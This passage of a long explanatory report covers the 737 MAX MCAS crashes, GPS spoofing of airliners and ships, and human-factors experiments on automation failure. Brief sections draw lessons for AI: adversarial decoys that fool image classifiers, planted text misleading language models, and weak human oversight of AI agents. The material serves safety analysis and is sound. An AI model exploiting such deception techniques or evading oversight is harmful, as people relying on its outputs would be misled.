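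It did this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The pilot's control column moves only the elevator, a hinged surface along the stabiliser's rear edge. Pilots normally use electric switches on the control wheel to adjust, or "trim", the stabiliser until the aircraft holds its path with no force on the column. When the stabiliser is far out of trim, the pilot has to keep pulling hard on the column.

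MCAS worked only with the autopilot off and the flaps retracted. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS did not compare them, so a high reading from either was enough to start it. If a pilot used the trim switches and the reading stayed high, MCAS waited five seconds and pushed the nose down again, with a limit on each push but none on the total.

Boeing first designed MCAS for fairly high speeds. In March 2016 it decided to extend the function to low speeds, where the stabiliser on the tail has to move further to have the same effect. Pilots assessed the new version in a simulator, and Boeing left the function's hazard rating unchanged. On the Ethiopian flight, one MCAS activation moved the stabiliser from 4.6 to 2.1 units on a scale from 0 (fully nose-down) to 17, which used up more than half of the remaining nose-down travel.

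### Five minutes on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau reconstructed the flight from the aircraft's recorders in its *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022). The plane left Addis Ababa for Nairobi on 10 March 2019 with 157 people aboard. The captain had about 8,100 flying hours, 103 of them on the MAX, and the first officer had 361 hours in total.

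At 5:38:44 Universal Time, just after lift-off, the left angle-of-attack reading became inaccurate and soon jumped to 74.5°, far above what an airliner reaches in a normal climb. The right sensor's reading never exceeded 15.3°.

The false number affected much more than MCAS. It set off the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and corrupted the captain's airspeed and altitude displays, while the first officer's stayed correct. A caution light came on for the anti-ice system, probably because the damaged sensor had lost its heater. *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*, by the French accident investigation bureau BEA, reports that messages that the two airspeeds and the two altitudes disagreed appeared five and seven seconds after the stick shaker started, but neither pilot mentioned them.

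One automatic comparison did detect the disagreement. Near the ground, the aircraft checks whether the guidance bars on the two pilots' displays match. They did not, so the bars disappeared. Eight seconds later the aircraft climbed through 400 feet, where the comparison is designed to end, and the bars came back.

The captain tried and failed twice to engage the autopilot, and asked, "What's going on?" A third attempt worked at 5:39:23. But this autopilot used the same bad data from the left side, where the false angle had produced a minimum safe speed higher than the aircraft's actual speed. The autopilot therefore lowered the nose to accelerate. It disconnected after 32 seconds, with the aircraft descending.

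By then the crew were retracting the flaps, which removed the last condition preventing MCAS from activating. At 5:40:00 it pushed the nose down for nine seconds, moving the stabiliser from 4.6 units to 2.1. The captain pulled back on the control column with about 90 pounds of force but trimmed the nose up for only two seconds, which brought the stabiliser to 2.3 units. MCAS pushed the nose down again at 5:40:22. The captain then held the trim switch for nine seconds, which cancelled the second push but left nearly all of the first in place. The first officer suggested the cut-out switches, which disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor, and the crew used them at about 5:40:38.

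The cut-out worked, and the stabiliser did not move when the computer issued a third nose-down command at 5:40:43. But the stabiliser was still at 2.3 units, so the pilots had to pull with 80 to 110 pounds of force to keep the aircraft from descending. The engines were still at take-off thrust, and at 5:41:20 the overspeed warning sounded as the aircraft passed its maximum operating speed of 340 knots. The captain's stick shaker, a warning for flying too slowly, was still going.

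At 5:41:47 the first officer offered to turn the manual trim wheel, which moves the stabiliser by cable, and within about ten seconds reported that it was not working. The crew asked to return to the airport. A minute later they reviewed the caution lights and read out "left alpha vane", the failed sensor, but did not connect it with the trim.

At about 5:43:11 the pilots apparently switched the electric trim back on, and the recorder shows two brief nose-up inputs. These were far too short to correct the trim, and restoring the power let MCAS move the stabiliser again. At 5:43:21 MCAS commanded nose-down trim for a fourth time, and the stabiliser went from 2.3 units to 1. The nose dropped by about eight degrees in 3.5 seconds. The recording stopped at 5:43:44, five minutes after the first false reading, and everyone aboard died.

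### A safety case that depended on the pilots

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it should not, and rated this hazard "major", the second-lowest of four levels. A major failure might reduce control or increase the crew's workload, but Boeing did not expect it to destroy the aircraft. The rating determined how much protection the design needed. If Boeing had rated the hazard "catastrophic", it would have struggled to justify relying on one sensor.

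The rating depended on how the pilots would respond. According to the NTSB, Boeing assumed that they would readily recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement, trim immediately to relieve the force on the column, and follow the memorised procedure if the movement continued, all without exceptional skill or strength. Boeing typically made the same assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator.

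Boeing used a simulator to test how quickly pilots would react to the hazard, but the test only moved the stabiliser as MCAS would have. It did not simulate the sensor fault, so there was no stick shaker and no airspeed or altitude disagreement. The Ethiopian crew had to identify several problems at once, rather than the single one in the test, and the earliest pointed to a stall, ice or a faulty airspeed reading. The test therefore left out the conditions most likely to slow pilots down.

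Three crews faced this fault in service, and the NTSB found that none of them responded as Boeing had assumed. The first crew, flying the Lion Air aircraft on the trip before it crashed, countered several pushes with electric trim before the captain tried the cut-out switches. The problem returned almost at once when he switched them back to normal, so he cut the motor out again and the crew finished the flight with the manual wheel. The next day's crew never used the cut-out. They trimmed against more than 20 pushes in six minutes, did not fully counter the last few, and crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people aboard. The Ethiopian crew used the cut-out 38 seconds after the first push.

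Crews responded very differently on the three flights, so a design that was safe only if they responded in one particular way had little margin. Three flights are too few to estimate how often crews would have recovered.

The first crash also led to fewer changes than it should have. On 7 November 2018, nine days later, the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual that described how a faulty sensor could cause repeated nose-down trim and told pilots to set the trim switches to cut-out and leave them there. Crews now had information that the Lion Air pilots had lacked, but MCAS was unchanged and safety still depended on the pilots' response. BEA adds that Ethiopian Airlines distributed the information through a document system that could not confirm whether pilots had read and understood it.

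### Why the trim wheel would not turn

The pilots had two ways to override MCAS. The trim switches could stop or reverse it, but it started again five seconds after the pilot let go. The cut-out switches stopped it for good, but they also disconnected the electric trim, the quickest way to undo what MCAS had already done, and left the pilots with only the manual trim wheel.

Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* explains why the wheel jams. When the stabiliser pushes the nose down, a pilot naturally pulls back on the column. That deflects the elevator, which adds to the air load on the stabiliser and makes it harder to move. Higher speed increases the load further.

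By 2020, Ethiopian investigators had tested in a training simulator whether pilots could turn the trim wheel by hand. A post on a pilots' forum, *Ethiopian interim report on Max 737* (2020), reproduces the results from their interim report. With the stabiliser 2.5 units out of trim, the pilots could not complete one turn of the wheel at 220 knots, and they could not move it at all at 250 and 300 knots. The accident aircraft was also 2.5 units out of trim when the first officer tried the wheel, according to FlightGlobal, and it was flying at 340 knots. Since one unit takes 15 turns, a full correction would have taken about 38 turns.

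In a separate test rig simulating 340 knots, turning the wheel took 21 pounds of force with the stabiliser in trim. With the stabiliser 1.5 units out of trim, it took 30 to 40 pounds, and nobody could turn the wheel with one hand. The rig could not simulate the accident flight, where the stabiliser was 2.5 units out of trim.

Reacting faster would not necessarily have avoided this problem. If the crew had used the cut-out switches right after the first nine-second push, when the aircraft was flying at about 267 knots, they would have stopped MCAS. But the stabiliser was already 2.5 units lower than before, and if the simulator is a fair guide, the wheel would have been stuck. They needed to hold the electric trim switch until the force on the column had gone, and only then cut out the motor. The Lion Air crew that landed safely had countered the pushes with electric trim before using the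 cut-out, which is probably why their wheel was still usable.

The Air Current's *vestigal design issue clouds 737 max crash investigations* reports that training material for the 737-200 in the early 1980s taught a "roller coaster" technique for trimming by hand against heavy air loads. Pilots relax their pull to unload the tail, turn the trim wheel while the nose drops, and then pull up again. The modern manual mentions relieving the air loads but gives no detailed instructions. The aircraft also loses height during the manoeuvre, and the Ethiopian aircraft was only about 1,500 feet above the airfield when the crew switched off the trim motor.

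### How much the crew contributed

The Ethiopian report names only MCAS as the probable cause. BEA agrees about MCAS but argues that the crew's actions also played a part, especially before MCAS first pushed the nose down. The crew did not complete the stall or unreliable-airspeed procedures, both of which call for disconnecting the automatic throttle. They kept trying to engage the autopilot and never reduced thrust, so the speed rose until the forces on the controls became unmanageable. BEA also notes that simulator crews found it instinctive to hold the trim switch for as long as necessary, but those crews flew after the accident and probably knew what to expect.

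The recordings support BEA's criticisms well, and a crew that had reduced thrust and kept trimming might well have survived. But the safety case still failed, because it was supposed to hold for ordinary crews under stress, including one with an inexperienced first officer. The first officer's instruments used the right-hand sensor, so they provided an independent check on the captain's. To use that check, one pilot had to compare the two sides while both pilots were dealing with alarms and, later, pulling on the control columns.

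Investigators also disagree about why the sensor failed. The NTSB and BEA think something hit it, most likely a bird, and the NTSB complained that the Ethiopian report left out the evidence. The cause matters for preventing sensor failures, but much less for judging MCAS, because a sensor on the outside of an aircraft can fail in many ways. On the Lion Air flights, the left sensor read a steady 20° too high instead of jumping suddenly as it did on flight 302, but MCAS pushed the nose down in both cases.

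### What each change to the design does

Regulators grounded the MAX after the second crash, and the FAA (2020) published its review for the aircraft's return to service on 18 November 2020. According to Boeing, the main software changes are that MCAS now turns on only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false high reading, and never moves the stabiliser further than pilots can counteract with the control column. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* also lists a change intended to help crews recognise and respond to a stabiliser movement caused by a bad sensor. Boeing also revised the manuals and pilot training.

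| Change | Link it breaks | Likely effect on flight 302 |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS compares both sensors | From one false reading to a push | No pushes, because the readings were up to 59° apart |
| One activation only | From the pilot's correction to the next push | One push, which the captain could have trimmed out for good |
| Limited movement | From a push to a loss of control | Enough elevator left to hold the nose up |
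| Better alerts, manuals and training | From the fault to a confused crew | Uncertain, because it depends on the crew |

Comparing the two sensors gives the most protection, and it is simple because the system doesn't have to determine which one is right. If they disagree, MCAS stays off, and the aircraft can do without it in ordinary flight. The comparison doesn't help if a common-cause failure, such as ice on both sensors, gives them the same wrong reading. The limit on how far MCAS can move the stabilizer still protects the aircraft in that case, because it applies whatever the readings are. Comparing two satellite receivers would likewise fail to detect a false signal that both accept.

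Limiting MCAS to a single activation would have been a weak safeguard on its own. The first push on flight 302 caused most of the trouble, and a crew that failed to trim it out would have faced the same heavy control column and stuck trim wheel. Together with the limit on how far MCAS can move the stabilizer, it makes a late or incomplete response much less dangerous. The software changes reduce what pilots must do correctly in the first few seconds, while the manual change after the Lion Air crash gave them more to remember.

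A bad sensor can still set off the stick shaker and corrupt the airspeed reading on one side, so alerts and training still matter. The NTSB also wanted the FAA to require manufacturers to test how pilots react to the full set of alerts a fault would produce, and to develop displays that show crews which problem to deal with first.

### What carries over to AI systems

MCAS followed its programmed rules, so investigators could trace the false angle-of-attack reading through the software and explain each nose-down command. Engineers could then change the rule responsible and install the correction in every aircraft. A learned system may have no single rule to change, and retraining it to fix one case can alter how it handles others.

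MCAS was still unsafe even though its failure was traceable. The FAA's order shows that the agency understood the basic mechanism within nine days of the first crash, but the second crash happened four months later. Understanding a failure prevents another accident only if people stop using the system or change it in time.

AI developers could justify a design the way Boeing did. Boeing gave the software more authority during development without raising the hazard rating, and it relied on pilots to catch errors after testing pilots under easier conditions. A developer could let an AI agent act in more situations after an update and still rely on an earlier finding that human supervision is adequate. Kahn and colleagues draw a similar lesson from MCAS, that keeping a human in the loop is not enough if the handover from machine to person is a weak point.

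The sensor comparison added to MCAS is harder to copy in AI systems than the limit on its authority. Two angle-of-attack sensors measure the same quantity, so a large difference means that something is broken. Two AI models can disagree about an ambiguous image when both are working normally, and switching off at every disagreement could make them useless. Engineers can limit what a system does without being able to predict or explain its errors. The limit has to apply to the total effect, because MCAS had a limit on each push but pushed the nose down more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight.

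## False satellite positions on flight decks and ships' bridges

A counterfeit satellite signal reaches all of an aircraft's or ship's receivers at once, so comparing them may not expose it, whereas comparing two sensors would have kept MCAS switched off on Ethiopian flight 302. The signal counts as deception even if the airliner or ship that accepts it is only passing through the area.

### Jamming and spoofing

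A GPS receiver measures how long radio signals take to arrive from several satellites, then works out the position and time that fit all the measurements. Radio waves cover about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so the receiver cannot find its position without also finding the exact time. Other equipment aboard often gets the time from the receiver.

Satellite navigation signals are weak when they reach a receiver. Jamming overwhelms them with noise, so the receiver stops giving a position. Spoofing sends imitations that the receiver accepts, so it calculates a wrong position, a wrong time or both. EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a bulletin from the European Union's aviation safety agency, rates spoofing as the greater risk. Crews usually notice jamming at once because equipment stops working, but they may take a while to notice spoofing, and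 no cockpit alert distinguishes the two.

A missing position prompts a crew to navigate some other way, but they keep steering by one that is wrong by a mile because nothing alerts them to the error. The US Army appears to consider false positions the greater risk. Todd Humphreys, who has taken part in GPS tests at the White Sands range in New Mexico, says in UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* that some tests in the region involve spoofing. The Army therefore placed powerful jammers around the edge of the range so that civilian aircraft would lose GPS rather than follow a counterfeit signal.

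Losing GPS is also dangerous. In May 2026 a medical flight struck a mountain in New Mexico while jamming was active, killing two pilots and two flight nurses. Humphreys thinks the aircraft probably encountered this protective jamming. RNT Foundation's *GPS jamming active when King Air struck mountain* (2026) argues that the jamming must have been a factor, but notes that the NTSB has not named it as the cause.

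### One false position in an airliner

Suppose an airliner is cruising on its route near a conflict zone when a counterfeit signal shifts its computed position sideways. Because the computed position is now off the route, the flight management system, the computer that holds the route and guides the autopilot, turns the aircraft to correct the error and steers it off its actual route. EASA lists uncommanded turns and departures from air traffic control clearances among the effects of interference.

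The inertial reference system ought to be a check on false satellite positions, because it senses the aircraft's own accelerations and rotations and needs no outside signal. But its errors grow with time, so many aircraft blend its position with the satellite position, and a false signal can then make the blended position wrong too.

The false time spreads separately from the false position and can upset the clock and the fuel calculations. The aircraft may also discard a controller's text message to the pilots if the time it carries appears wrong. EASA's revised list of radio phrases includes one for pilots to request a time check.

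The terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position and height with a stored map of the ground. If the false position lies over mountains, or the satellite altitude is too low, the system may issue a spoken warning to pull up while the aircraft is flying safely in cruise. Some crews have obeyed and climbed steeply without coordinating with controllers. Terrain warnings take priority over traffic alerts, so a crew responding to a false terrain warning may get less warning of an aircraft above.

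The aircraft also broadcasts its position to controllers and other aircraft. If that position is false, the deception spreads from one flight deck to everyone who relies on the broadcast. A controller with radar can see where the aircraft really is, but EASA warns that some ground equipment also relies on satellites for timing.

IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the airlines' trade association, draws on about 370,000 flights and finds that receivers often need more than 30 minutes to recover after an aircraft leaves the area of interference. An airliner at 450 knots covers 225 nautical miles in 30 minutes, so its receivers can still give the crew a bad position on approach to an airport far from the transmitter.

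### One false position on a ship's bridge

On the night of 4 May 2022, the 225-metre bulk carrier Rosco Poplar nearly ran aground on the Great Barrier Reef while heading through Hydrographers Passage with a local pilot aboard. The incident, described in the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Near grounding of Rosco Poplar, off Bond Reef, Hydrographers Passage, Queensland* (2024), shows how far a single wrong position can spread on a ship. The likely cause was a broken antenna rather than spoofing, but the wiring would have carried a counterfeit position to the same screens.

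The ship had three GPS units, but a selector switch sent the output of only one to the rest of the bridge. The distribution box had two input sockets, and somebody had split that single output to fill both, so the apparent backup carried the same signal. The box sent the position to both electronic chart displays, both radars and the automatic identification system (AIS), which broadcasts a ship's position to other ships and to the shore.

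The displayed position was 1,000 metres from the ship by 2:52 a.m. and 1,704 metres away by 3:11. Between those times the error grew by about 37 metres a minute, little more than one knot, in a passage where the tide was expected to run at up to 5.4 knots. No alarm sounded because the GPS unit still showed acceptable accuracy.

The pilot's portable navigation unit had its own GPS, but it showed the position from the ship's GPS because the pilot had plugged it into the ship's AIS. The pilot believed that the unit was independent. Its software could sound an alarm if the two positions differed by more than 100 metres, but only if that option was switched on. At 3:01 the second mate cross-checked the ship's position using the range and bearing of a lighthouse from the electronic chart. The chart had calculated both from the false position, so the ship appeared to be on track.

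At 3:11 the pilot noticed that a sector light, which shows white over safe water and red over danger, had turned red. The pilot ordered a turn, and the ship passed less than 200 metres from Bond Reef instead of the usual 1,500. The light was an independent check because its colour depended only on the ship's actual position.

The AIS display ashore had shown the same false position as the bridge. At about 3:13 the correct position returned to the screens in both places, and the traffic service ashore received a grounding alert. The operator took the alert for a software error and only made contact with the ship at 3:36.

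A helmsman was steering Rosco Poplar to the pilot's orders, and the pilot relied on the false position to choose the headings. The effect was much the same as on ships whose autopilot follows a planned track, where a false position can turn the rudder without anyone giving an order.

| Equipment | Why it seems separate | What it may share |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner's terrain warning | It has its own computer and voice | The satellite position and altitude |
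| Cockpit clock | It shows time, not place | The satellite receiver's time |
| Controller's picture of the aircraft | It is on the ground | The position that the aircraft broadcasts |
| Ship's second chart display | It is another screen and computer | The selected GPS unit |
| Position figures on a ship's radar | The echoes beside them are independent | The selected GPS unit |
| Marine pilot's portable unit | The pilot carries it aboard | The ship's position, if plugged in |

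Britain's Royal Institute of Navigation has warned that the maritime distress system also relies on satellite position and time (Safety4Sea, 2026). A ship that ran aground because of a false position could therefore send rescuers to the wrong place.

### How common interference has become

IATA (2026) counted 193% more reports of GPS spoofing of airliners in 2025 than in 2023, and 67% more reports of jamming. These counts depend on crews filing reports, but IATA also collects data that aircraft record automatically. In those data, aircraft lost the GPS signal 39.9 times per 1,000 flights in 2023, 56.1 times in 2024 and, provisionally, 57.1 times in 2025. Interference that blocks the signal therefore seems to have levelled off at a high rate.

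The recorded data don't show whether spoofing has also levelled off, because a receiver can accept a counterfeit signal without losing reception. IATA is still developing a separate measure for spoofing. EASA (2026) looks for it by flagging aircraft whose successive broadcast positions would require a physically impossible speed. This method catches a sudden jump but would miss a position that drifts as slowly as Rosco Poplar's did. In the 30 days to 25 November 2026, EASA's list of airspace regions mainly affected by interference had 49 entries, from Helsinki to Bangkok.

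Figures for shipping are rougher. The Royal Institute of Navigation, in an account reproduced in RNT Foundation's *GNSS Interference in Maritime*, says hundreds of vessels are affected each day. According to Shipping Telegraph's *Mapping GNSS interference on shipping from the Black Sea to the Gulf*, disruption now extends to all the main commercial shipping corridors. Local counts can fall while the danger remains. MSCIO (2025), a European naval centre that collects reports from merchant ships, told masters in September 2025 not to trust the recent low statistics.

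### The grounding of the Marco Polo

The best-documented ship casualty of this kind began with a date error rather than an attack. On 22 October 2023 the ferry Marco Polo was sailing from Trelleborg to Karlshamn in southern Sweden with 75 people aboard. According to the Swedish Accident Investigation Authority's *MARCO POLO* (2025), at one second before 2 a.m. the date in the GPS receiver supplying the bridge jumped back to March 2004 because the receiver's software was too old to handle later dates. The chart display and radars rejected the signal, and alarms sounded.

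So far the equipment had failed obviously, as Bainbridge advised that equipment should. But the chart display then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading, speed and assumed drift. It drew the estimate the same way it would have drawn a satellite position. Once the crew had acknowledged the alarms, only small markings at the side of the screen showed that the satellite position had been lost.

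The watch changed at that moment. The outgoing second officer knew the receiver had lost its position, saw that the ship's other receiver was working, and assumed the incoming third officer knew what to do. A switch at the chart table could have selected the working receiver. The third officer was on this route for the first time and saw nothing wrong with the main displays.

One of the two radars could not do dead reckoning and showed an empty box instead of a position. The third officer concluded that this radar was the faulty one. The crew restarted it four times and left it off for about half an hour. Its echoes, which did not depend on GPS, would have shown land on the wrong side of the ship.

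The display plotted the ship as drifting two degrees to the right, when it was drifting two or three degrees to the left. At 17 knots, an error of four to five degrees puts a ship about 2.5 to 3 nautical miles from its plotted position after two hours. The route passed 0.8 miles east of the island of Hanö, but the ferry went west of the island in fog and struck a shoal at 5:13. The display showed the ferry on course, so the master turned towards what seemed to be the harbour approach, and at 5:24 the ferry ran hard aground.

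Even then the master, still relying on the false position, told the company that the ship was drifting without propulsion, and the crew told the passengers the same. When the rescue centre pointed out that the ship's AIS track showed it on a shoal, the master replied that the chart display put it in 30 metres of water. The master checked another way and accepted that the ship was aground only after a second call, at 6:49. Nobody was hurt, but heavy fuel oil polluted the coast.

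This crew had more than three hours to decide, compared with about a minute for the Patriot crews, but the extra time did not help because nobody used it to make an independent check. They had not plotted positions on the paper charts, and the echo sounder, which measures depth, had been off since departure. The investigators blamed inadequate procedures for navigating safely after losing GPS and listed reliance on a single method as a contributing cause. Other vessels with the same receiver and software reportedly had the same problem, which would make it a common-cause failure across otherwise unrelated ships.

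### What is known about MSC Antonia

The grounding of the container ship MSC Antonia is a more likely case of deception, but the evidence is weaker. The ship ran aground near the Eliza Shoals off Jeddah on 10 May 2025. Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025) reports that its AIS track had been jumping long distances, once to a point about 80 kilometres inland. The jumps are strong evidence of interference with the ship's broadcast position.

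Whether the interference caused the grounding is less certain. Schuler (2025), in *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding*, reports that Captain Steve Bomgardner of the ship-tracking company Pole Star Global blamed fake signals that gave the crew inaccurate positions. A casualty report by Lloyd's List Intelligence reached a similar conclusion. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* notes that the shipping company had not publicly confirmed that spoofing was the cause, and describes the outside analyses as independent. But both analyses used the ship's AIS track, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

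The track also cannot show what the crew saw, because a ship's AIS and chart display can give different positions. On Rosco Poplar both gave the same wrong position, but on the Marco Polo only the chart display was wrong. A position 80 kilometres inland should make a crew suspicious, so deception would explain the grounding better if a smaller, more believable error occurred between the jumps. The ship's voyage data recorder could show whether one did.

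The same caution applies to the collision between the tankers Front Eagle and Adalynn in the Gulf of Oman on 17 June 2025. Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference in Ship Collision, Fires, Grounding* describes active interference in the area and AIS tracks that show the ships turning towards each other, but those tracks use positions from the satellite signal that was under attack.

### What regulators tell crews to do

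EASA recommends that before take-off, pilots plan a route and approach that do not need satellites and confirm that backup equipment works. It also asks airlines to make sure that any substitute for a broken system does not itself rely on satellites, which guards against common-cause failure.

In flight, crews should compare the displayed position with ground radio beacons, and satellite time with another clock. IATA adds comparisons with the inertial system and visual references, and a position check with air traffic control before troubleshooting. If the positions disagree, crews revert to beacons or inertial navigation, or ask a controller to guide them by radar, and then land using a conventional approach. EASA also suggests monitoring the aircraft's estimate of its position uncertainty. This check is weaker if the estimate relies on the satellite receiver, which can report good accuracy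 even when its position is false, as Rosco Poplar's GPS unit did throughout.

EASA refers crews to the manufacturer's instructions on when to disconnect the satellite input, rather than giving a general rule, because aircraft differ in how they blend their position sources. Disconnecting early keeps a false signal out of the inertial position but leaves the crew with a position that slowly drifts. If the crew waits for symptoms, the blended position may already be wrong. Reconnecting is also risky, because a receiver can still be wrong after the aircraft has left the area of interference. The crew should trust the satellite position again only once it matches a source that the interference could not have affected.

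At sea, the traditional ways to check a position are bearings on landmarks, radar ranges and parallel indexing, in which the navigator checks that a fixed object's radar echo moves along a line drawn parallel to the planned track. MSCIO advises ships in affected waters to consider navigating without electronics. The interval between checks matters as much as the method. Rosco Poplar's procedures called for a cross-check at least every 30 minutes in confined waters. At 37 metres a minute, the error could grow by 1,100 metres between checks, most of the distance the ship was supposed to keep from the reef.

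EASA's bulletin includes no trial results for these measures, so the evidence that they work is indirect. IATA counted 51 airline accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, when GPS loss was widespread enough to have caused many more if crews had no workable fallback. But that record mostly concerns lost signals rather than false ones, and crews also had help from controllers and ground beacons, so the effect of their own actions can't be isolated. On Rosco Poplar, a look out of the window revealed the error, but late. The pilots in New Mexico knew about their GPS failure and had reported it, but they still hit a mountain.

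Checking also takes effort. In a survey of 245 mariners reported in The Navigator's *GNSS interference, workload and fatigue* (2026), only a quarter said that interference had little or no effect on their workload. A ship with a small crew may have nobody free to take bearings when they are most needed.

### Terrain warnings that crews may learn to ignore

Pilots train to obey a "pull up" warning at once because a real one may leave only seconds. Spoofing weakens that reason by triggering false warnings. If a crew on a spoofed route hears 20 false warnings for every real one, ignoring the warning is right 20 times out of 21, but the other time it can kill everyone aboard. Airliners do still fly into terrain, and one such crash in IATA's figures for 2025 killed 48 people.

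In the incidents that EASA describes, crews obeyed false warnings and climbed into airspace that controllers had not cleared, so these incidents do not show that pilots have started to ignore the system. Evidence that people learn to dismiss alarms is easier to find at sea. The Marco Polo's second officer had seen similar GPS problems before and left the bridge within minutes of the alarms, and the operator watching Rosco Poplar mistook a correct grounding alert for a fault.

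EASA's new radio phrases are meant to make it safer for pilots to keep responding to terrain warnings that may come from interference. A pilot who climbs because of such a warning announces a "GNSS pull up" and the level the aircraft is passing, and the controller warns other traffic. Climbing is sensible at night or in cloud, when the crew cannot see the ground. Some climbs will be needless, but the practice preserves the habit that saves the aircraft when a warning is real. However, the phrases do not reduce the number of false warnings, and the more of them a crew hears, the harder the habit will be to keep.

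### Decoys against machine vision

Deception can also target cameras. A dummy vehicle may have the features that a learned classifier associates with a real one, and paint, netting or an added pattern may make a real vehicle look like something else. People have long used such tricks against human observers. Different ones may work on a model, because it can rely on details of shape or texture that a person would not notice or would give little weight.

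A ship has only one true position, so the crew can check for spoofing by looking for a lighthouse or a depth reading that contradicts the satellite position. A decoy leaves no counterfeit signal to find, because the camera accurately records what is in front of it and the model then misinterprets the picture. Since the error is in the interpretation, it does not help to prove that the image is authentic or to add a second camera that feeds the same model.

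A better check uses a different kind of evidence, such as heat, radar, movement over several hours or a report from someone nearby. An analyst who looks at the picture may also notice what the model missed, though less reliably if the model has already boxed and labelled the object. Experiments with deliberately misleading AI cues measure this effect. Planted text can similarly mislead language models that read documents.

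A spoofing transmitter affects only receivers within its range, whereas a disguise that exploits a flaw in a model could work wherever a copy of that model is in use. Distance, light and viewing angle would spoil many attempts, so a disguise that fools one copy once will not necessarily fool the others. But the deceiver can keep trying and reuse whatever works. Units using the model may not notice for some time, because each sees an ordinary label with high confidence.

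## Experiments on teams whose machine gives wrong answers

In a laboratory, researchers choose when the machine is wrong and already know the right answer, so they can compare what people do when it is right and when it is wrong. Nobody can rerun the night of the Gettysburg shootdown with a working IFF set to see whether the crew would have held fire. Researchers can also count the errors that people catch, which accident reports mostly miss. However, the experiments are less realistic because many participants are students, the tasks are short, and a wrong answer harms nobody.

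### Does more automation make failures worse?

Many human-factors researchers expect that as a machine takes over more of a task, people will do better while it works but worse once it fails. They call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defended this idea in 2020 in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" stands for degree of automation). Their main evidence was a 2014 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier experiments, by three of them and another colleague.

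The meta-analysis covered 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. The researchers divided tasks into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They ranked the degree of automation by which stages the machine handled and how much of each it did. In a hospital, for example, a machine could flag an abnormal reading, combine the symptoms into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, or run the pump that delivers the drug. A machine that recommends a treatment ranks higher than one that only flags the reading.

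Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the researchers compared only the order of the results. For each experiment they calculated Kendall's tau, which takes the conditions two at a time and checks whether the more automated one also gave the better performance. Apart from an adjustment for ties, the formula is:

tau = (pairs where more automation went with better performance − pairs where it went with worse) / all pairs

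Tau is +1 if performance improved at every step up in automation and −1 if it worsened at every step. It averaged +0.51 across 16 experiments for routine work and −0.34 across nine for work after the automation had failed. The routine result is solid, but the failure result is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which is more lenient, and only five of the nine experiments clearly showed the expected decline.

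The pattern was stronger in the six experiments that compared a machine that analyses information with one that also helps choose the action, with averages of +0.68 and −0.90. The researchers therefore advised designers to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a person may have to take over. But ranks don't show how much worse people did, so a designer can't tell from them whether a failure lowers performance by 2% or by half.

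The meta-analysis also provides less evidence about wrong answers than about lost automation. Its failure measure covered complete breakdowns, after which people had to do the task by hand. The researchers treated following wrong advice as one of several signs of poor situation awareness, a weak grasp of what the system is doing. Awareness tended to fall as automation rose, with an average tau of −0.29 across 11 experiments, but four showed no effect and two showed the reverse.

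A later experiment, *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025), comes closer to testing the effect of wrong answers. Participants in simulated air traffic control could have two aids at once, one that highlighted aircraft that might come into conflict and another that did more of the job. The results suggest that having both helps people notice when the more automated aid fails, as long as the highlighting still works. If the highlighting fails too, it no longer serves as a backup, and people do worse, apparently because they have relied on it to direct their attention.

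### The dispute over nuclear control rooms

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect on licensed operating crews, who worked through realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. They compared manual work with three degrees of automation in a computerised aid for testing the plant's pressure relief system. Situation awareness rose with automation, contrary to the prediction that it would fall. The researchers found none of the predicted effects on workload or on how crews handled a failure, and they warned designers against applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

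Wickens and colleagues object mainly that the simulated failure was in the plant, where a valve failed to close, while the aid kept working. Such an aid might well make plant faults easier to handle, so the crews' steady performance is no surprise. Testing the lumberjack effect would require the aid itself to disappear or suggest a wrong step.

They also object to how the study measured awareness. Operators said which plant readings were important, but an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare the two sides of the trade-off. The operators' own ratings did suggest that they felt more out of touch as automation increased. With eight crews in each condition, a change that made a quarter of them mishandle the valve would affect only two crews, which is easy to miss among ordinary differences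 between crews.

Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) that the critique had misrepresented their work on one point, and they kept their conclusion. In answer to another critic, they took Perrow's view that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so that no amount of data from simple tasks can reliably predict what a control-room crew will do.

Wickens and colleagues seem right about the valve. The study shows that a working aid did not detectably weaken crews facing a plant fault, but it could not show what the same crews do when the aid is wrong. Jamieson and Skraaning are right that the meta-analysis is a weak basis for predictions about professionals, since only three of its 18 experiments used experts, and Wickens and colleagues concede that studies with real operators are scarce. The two groups still disagree about whether trained crews' performance suffers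 as much as students' when their own aid fails. An experiment to settle this would need licensed crews, an aid that occasionally suggests a wrong step, and measurements both when the aid is right and when it is wrong.

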